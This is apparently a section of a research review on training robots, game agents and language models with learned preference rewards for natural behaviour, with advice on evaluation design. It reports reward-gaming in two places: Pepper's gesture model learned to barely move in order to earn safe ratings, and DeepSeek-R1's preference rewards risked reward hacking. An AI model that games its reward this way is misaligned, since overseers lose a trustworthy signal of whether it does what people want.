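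Both policies in a pair should start from the same simulated state, so that neither gets an easier throw to catch. On real robots, conditions also drift as parts wear and the light changes. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) deals with this on a two-armed robot by running every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement. The operator does not know which policy is running. The same design would transfer directly to the real Shadow Hand.

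Every round should use the same opponents: the original policies and the versions that received equal extra training. If the opponents change, a larger margin could mean only that the opponents got worse. The mix of tasks should also stay fixed, because a round with more pen comparisons would have a higher overall margin even if no policy had improved. Atreya and colleagues similarly note that the standard Bradley-Terry ranking model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, but a task that is very easy or very hard for both policies can hide the difference between them.

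Because of the risk of over-optimisation, only human answers should count as evidence of greater naturalness, not the naturalness model's own score.

The number of comparisons depends on whether the researchers want a result for each task. If the true margin is 22 points and half the answers are "not sure", about 75 comparisons per task give an 80% chance of detecting the margin at the 5% level. For 17 tasks, that is 1,275 comparisons. Twenty new judges could share them, and each would need about 10 to 20 minutes. Rounds one to three could use 500 comparisons each, which is enough to follow the overall margin, and the final round could use all 1,275.

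Task success needs a different calculation. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, ran most simulated tasks 200 times for each policy and condition, and real tasks 50 times. They note that their uncertainty estimates apply only to the policies they tested and leave out the randomness of training. On the simulated hands, that randomness is the larger source of uncertainty. The success rates of ten policies trained for the same task often have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so their average has a standard error of about 8 points however many times each policy runs. After about a hundred attempts per policy, training more policies reduces the uncertainty more than running the existing ones again. Comparing each corrected policy with the one it came from would also remove some of the variation.

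Some tasks need a graded score as well. Both versions scored zero on the switch, though one may have moved it most of the way. The TRI LBM Team divide longer tasks into milestones and report the share completed. Abuelsamen cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which establishing a difference took 80 trials with success-or-failure scoring but only 18 with a continuous score.

Human scoring needs checking too. In the TRI LBM Team's study, a separate group of people re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts. They disagreed with the recorded success in 2.3% of cases and with the milestone answers in 6.3%. Judgements of naturalness would probably vary more, which is another reason to show some pairs to several judges.

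The results should then appear task by task, with preference and success in the same table and preference among successful pairs listed separately. This makes it easy to spot a corrected policy that wins on naturalness but has a success rate 21 points lower. Averages over all tasks can follow, treating each task as one data point.

Finally, the researchers should choose the unseen tasks before they start, so that they can't select only those where the method happens to work. Six is the smallest number for which a unanimous result would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and ten would allow for one or two tasks with the opposite result. About half could be variations on the training tasks, like the egg and the pen. The rest should require finger movements that don't appear in the training tasks, such as turning a key or folding a cloth.

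## Results on walking robots, game agents and language models

In the hand study, people compared movements, the researchers added a score learned from these comparisons to a written task reward, and people then judged the corrected hands. Later studies of robots, games and language models each change at least one of these steps. Some use a language model instead of human labellers, some have no task reward, and most measure something other than how natural the behaviour looks.

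### Language models as judges of walking

To save people time on labelling, a language model can answer the comparison questions instead. *LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for four-legged robots and robot hands. A person first describes the task and how the robot should move, for example walking on flat ground with a bounding gait. The language model then compares pairs of recordings against that description.

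The researchers used recordings made of numbers instead of video because models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o could not follow fine movement in video and were slow and expensive to use with it. For walking, the numbers include the commanded and actual velocity, the height and tilt of the body, and which feet are touching the ground. In the prompt, the researchers also ask for standards that change during training. Early on, a robot that stands up should rank above one that lies down, even though neither can walk yet.

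A language model's answers can be wrong, so Jian and colleagues assume that 15% of them are random. If $P$ is the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula, they train with

$$P' = 0.85\,P + 0.15 \times 0.5.$$

$P'$ can't exceed 0.925, however far apart the two scores are. This limits the influence of a wrong answer, much as the bounded output of the naturalness model for the hands does.

The robot's total reward is $r_E + \beta r_P$, where $r_E$ is the engineered reward and $r_P$ is the learned score. The weight $\beta$ is 1 for every task except the backflip, where it is 50 because some terms of the engineered reward are very large.

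This resembles the combined reward for the hands, except that the learned score also reflects progress on the task, because the researchers described the main objectives of the engineered reward in the prompt. Jian and colleagues report faster learning, better final performance, precise control of gait and rhythm, and a backflip that handcrafted rewards could not produce. Their main results cover performance and how well the robot follows the description, but don't include human ratings of how natural it looks.

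Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, removed the engineered reward altogether. Their simulated robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, had to walk at a commanded velocity over flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles. When they ran LAPP without its engineered reward, the robot did not learn to walk usefully. They argue that one overall question forces the language model to weigh speed, balance and smoothness against each other in a single answer, so their method asks about each separately. They checked the answers against an expert-written reward on 100 pairs of recordings:

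| Way of asking | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's prompt | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, each used several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The 98% figure is weak evidence that the language model can judge what looks smooth to people. The prompt defines smoothness as small differences between successive motor commands and few stumbles, and the expert reward already contains a term for the differences between commands. A formula could have judged that part of the definition without a language model.

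A separate part of the reward model scores each criterion, and a weighted sum combines the scores. Velocity has a weight of 1.5 and stability 1.0. Smoothness has a weight of 0.1 on flat ground and waves, to avoid restricting the robot's movement, and 0.25 on stairs and obstacles, where stumbling matters more. High smoothness weights led to poor performance.

Smoothness still did more than break ties. The robot didn't learn to walk from velocity and stability together, but it learned something from smoothness alone, probably because the smoothness prompt also covers stumbling, which a robot has to avoid to walk at all.

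The reward at each step is the change in the combined score $\sigma$:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}).$$

Rewarding the change in score cancels out any constant added to every score, so the arbitrary zero point of a learned score no longer matters. Performance was much worse without this step. It would suit the hands less well, because if later rewards count fully, the changes add up to the last score minus the first, and fingers that twist and then untwist incur no overall penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each score in between keeps only about a hundredth of its usual weight.

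The policies followed velocity commands at least as well as those trained on the expert reward and kept the robot's body closer to level. No people judged the walking. Using a language model to judge the hands would also bring back the original difficulty, because someone would have to describe natural finger movement in words. The model might know more about human movement than the prompt contains, but checking this would require comparing its answers with people's.

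### People as judges

People may want different things from the same robot. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model for each person, then a set of policies that balance these models in different proportions. Each person can choose the policy that suits them best. The method uses no hand-written task reward.

In the one experiment with human judges, two of the authors compared clips of a simulated running robot. One was told to favour fast running and the other to favour calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes. The robot took long, bounding strides when trained only on the first person's answers, and moved in a low crouch and covered less ground when trained only on the second person's. Adikari and colleagues describe the policy trained on both people's answers as balanced between the two, but this is their own reading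 of the trajectories, and they present the experiment only as a proof of concept.

In the larger tests, the answers came from two judges, which were programs with conflicting aims. Pooling their answers into one reward model produced almost no progress. The comparison somewhat favours LEMUR, because it counts the best of six policies for each judge, whereas the pooled method has only one policy for both.

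Separate models would probably not have helped in the hand study, because each labeller's answers were spread thinly over 17 tasks. Far fewer answers can be enough when they only have to determine a few numbers. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) starts with a policy that can already walk in many styles. Five numbers control it: the speed, the pitch of the body, and one value for each of three gaits. A user asks for, say, playful movement, and GPT-4 proposes four sets of numbers. The user watches the results and ranks them. The method then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to find five numbers that fit the ranking, which the robot can use without further training.

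In the first user study, 11 people watched behaviours meant to look happy, sad, scared, angry or excited. They preferred this method's version in about 76% of comparisons with the alternatives. In the second study, five people each described two expressions of their own, ranked the candidates and rated the final behaviours out of 7 for how well they matched the descriptions. The average rating was 5.5, compared with 4.0 when the candidates were random and 3.9 when GPT-4 chose the numbers without any ranking.

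These ratings show that people recognised the expression they had asked for, not that they found the movement natural. A robot might look convincingly scared because it moves jerkily.

*Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles the human evaluation of the hands. GPT-4.1 wrote joint commands for Pepper, a humanoid robot, to accompany 50 spoken phrases such as greetings and apologies. In each of five rounds, 50 new people rated videos of the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. The researchers turned the ratings into preference pairs and fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred outputs more likely without training a separate reward model. They also added a summary of the viewers' comments to the prompt.

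The last round's gestures scored significantly higher than the first round's on all three measures. For gestures of encouragement, relevance rose from 2.00 to 2.78. The largest gain in expressiveness was only 0.32. Ratings jumped in the second round, partly fell back, then stabilised and rose again. Each round had new viewers, so the improvement does not depend on the tastes of people who had already supplied training data. Such dependence is a weakness of the hand study.

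When Lee and colleagues tested the two kinds of feedback separately, the comments in the prompt produced the largest gains, while fine-tuning helped mainly with relevance and fluidity.

The gestures also became less varied. After viewers criticised the arm movements, the model largely stopped moving the arms, and in the third round it often only nodded. By the fifth round, if the comments were removed from its prompt, the fine-tuned model used the same four or five gestures for every kind of phrase. Viewers tolerated too little movement better than awkward movement, so moving less was a safe way to earn a good rating. There was no task reward to discourage this, whereas a robot hand that has to catch a ball would fail its task if it kept still.

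### Moving a game agent from points to style

A game agent can score well while playing in a way that looks unnatural to people. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called ALIGN-GAP, which trains a reward model to score stretches of play in a target style higher than stretches of the agent's own play. The target play counts as preferred in every pair, so no person compares the two. This makes the model similar to the discriminators that learn from motion recordings.

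The target play in the experiments came from other agents, although the researchers describe it as human. For three simulated walking and running robots, they trained agents to stand in for people by changing the weights in the environment reward. One of these agents received no reward for moving forward. For Atari games, they took recordings of agents in training from Google's Atari Replay Datasets, sorted them into styles automatically, and kept only ten episodes of each style.

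The agent first learns to maximise the environment reward, such as points in a game. The method then measures the preference score relative to this starting point:

$$R_{\text{cal}}(\tau) = R(\tau) - R(\tau').$$

Here $\tau$ is the agent's current behaviour, and $\tau'$ pairs the same states with the actions the original agent would have chosen in them. An agent that behaves as before therefore earns zero, and it earns a positive reward only by matching the target style more closely than the original agent did.

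The training reward shifts gradually from the environment reward to this score:

$$R_t = (1 - \alpha(t))\, r_{\text{env}} + \alpha(t)\, R_{\text{cal}}, \qquad \alpha(t) = \frac{t}{T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total, one million in these experiments. Suppose a change in behaviour loses one point of environment reward and gains one point of preference score. It starts to pay halfway through training. A change that loses three points and gains one pays only in the last quarter.

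The gradual shift prevented some severe losses of skill. For one running style, the target play earned an environment return of 105.3. An agent that switched to the preference model all at once finished 105.4 below this, at about zero, while the agent trained with ALIGN-GAP finished 0.9 below. A faster schedule, in which $\alpha$ passes one half after about 14% of training, worked about as well on the running robot, so the exact shape of the curve may not matter much.

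By the end of the schedule, the environment reward has no weight. That makes sense when the aim is to copy a style, even one that scores badly. But with this schedule, the hands would finish training on naturalness alone, with no penalty for dropping the ball. Designers could keep the gradual start but stop $\alpha$ at a low value such as 0.2.

ALIGN-GAP beat the other fine-tuning methods on 17 of 21 tasks, each a combination of an environment and a target style. It won nine of 12 with the simulated robots and eight of nine with Atari games. The winner is the method whose return is closest to that of the target play, whether above or below it, so a method can win while losing most of the original agent's score. In Pac-Man, for example, the original agent averaged 2,252 points and one of the target styles averaged 148. ALIGN-GAP succeeded on that task with a score 134 points above the target.

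Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can also earn the same return while moving quite differently. For the simulated robots, they report that human evaluations and the stand-ins' own rewards ranked the methods in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. But the evaluations measured resemblance to a stand-in, so they do not show that the agents looked more human.

### Correct answers that are hard to read

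A language model trained to give correct answers has some of the same freedom as the hands, because many chains of reasoning can lead to one answer. R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), learned from rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. It solved difficult problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

For the next model, R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but the researchers kept it to make the reasoning more readable.

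This reward is a hand-written regulariser that uses no human judges or learned model. It works because language mixing is easy to measure, as is a dragging foot. Like most such formulas, it captures only part of what people want, since reasoning written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

DeepSeek-AI used learned preference models too, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. It found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

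### Findings that recur and findings from a single study

| Case | Who judged | What the learned score was added to | Main measure | Did people find the behaviour more natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | five people | task reward | human comparisons and task success | yes, but the same five people judged |
| LAPP | a language model | engineered reward | learning speed and performance | not among the headline results |
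| MAPL | a language model | nothing | velocity tracking | not tested |
| LEMUR, human experiment | two authors | nothing | the authors' view of the gait | not tested independently |
| Expressive quadrupeds | users | nothing; it set the controls of a trained policy | match to an expression | not tested |
| Pepper's gestures | 250 viewers | nothing | viewers' ratings | yes, they rated it more fluid |
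| ALIGN-GAP | nobody; target play always won | environment reward, which faded out | closeness to the target's return | not tested |

The best-supported finding is that training on a preference score alone can destroy task performance. This happened with the hands, with LAPP's walking robots and with game agents that switched rewards abruptly. MAPL avoided this by including the task in its questions, so a written task reward may be unnecessary if the judgements cover the task well enough.

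Better-looking behaviour also had drawbacks in several settings. The hands completed fewer tasks, Pepper's gestures became repetitive, and DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered performance.

People rated the movement of the hands and the gestures better after several rounds of human feedback. Only the hand study found this while keeping a task reward and used one naturalness model across many different tasks. The only evidence that fading out the environment reward helps comes from ALIGN-GAP. Replacing labellers with a language model worked for teaching robots to walk, but these results do not show that its ratings of natural movement match people's.
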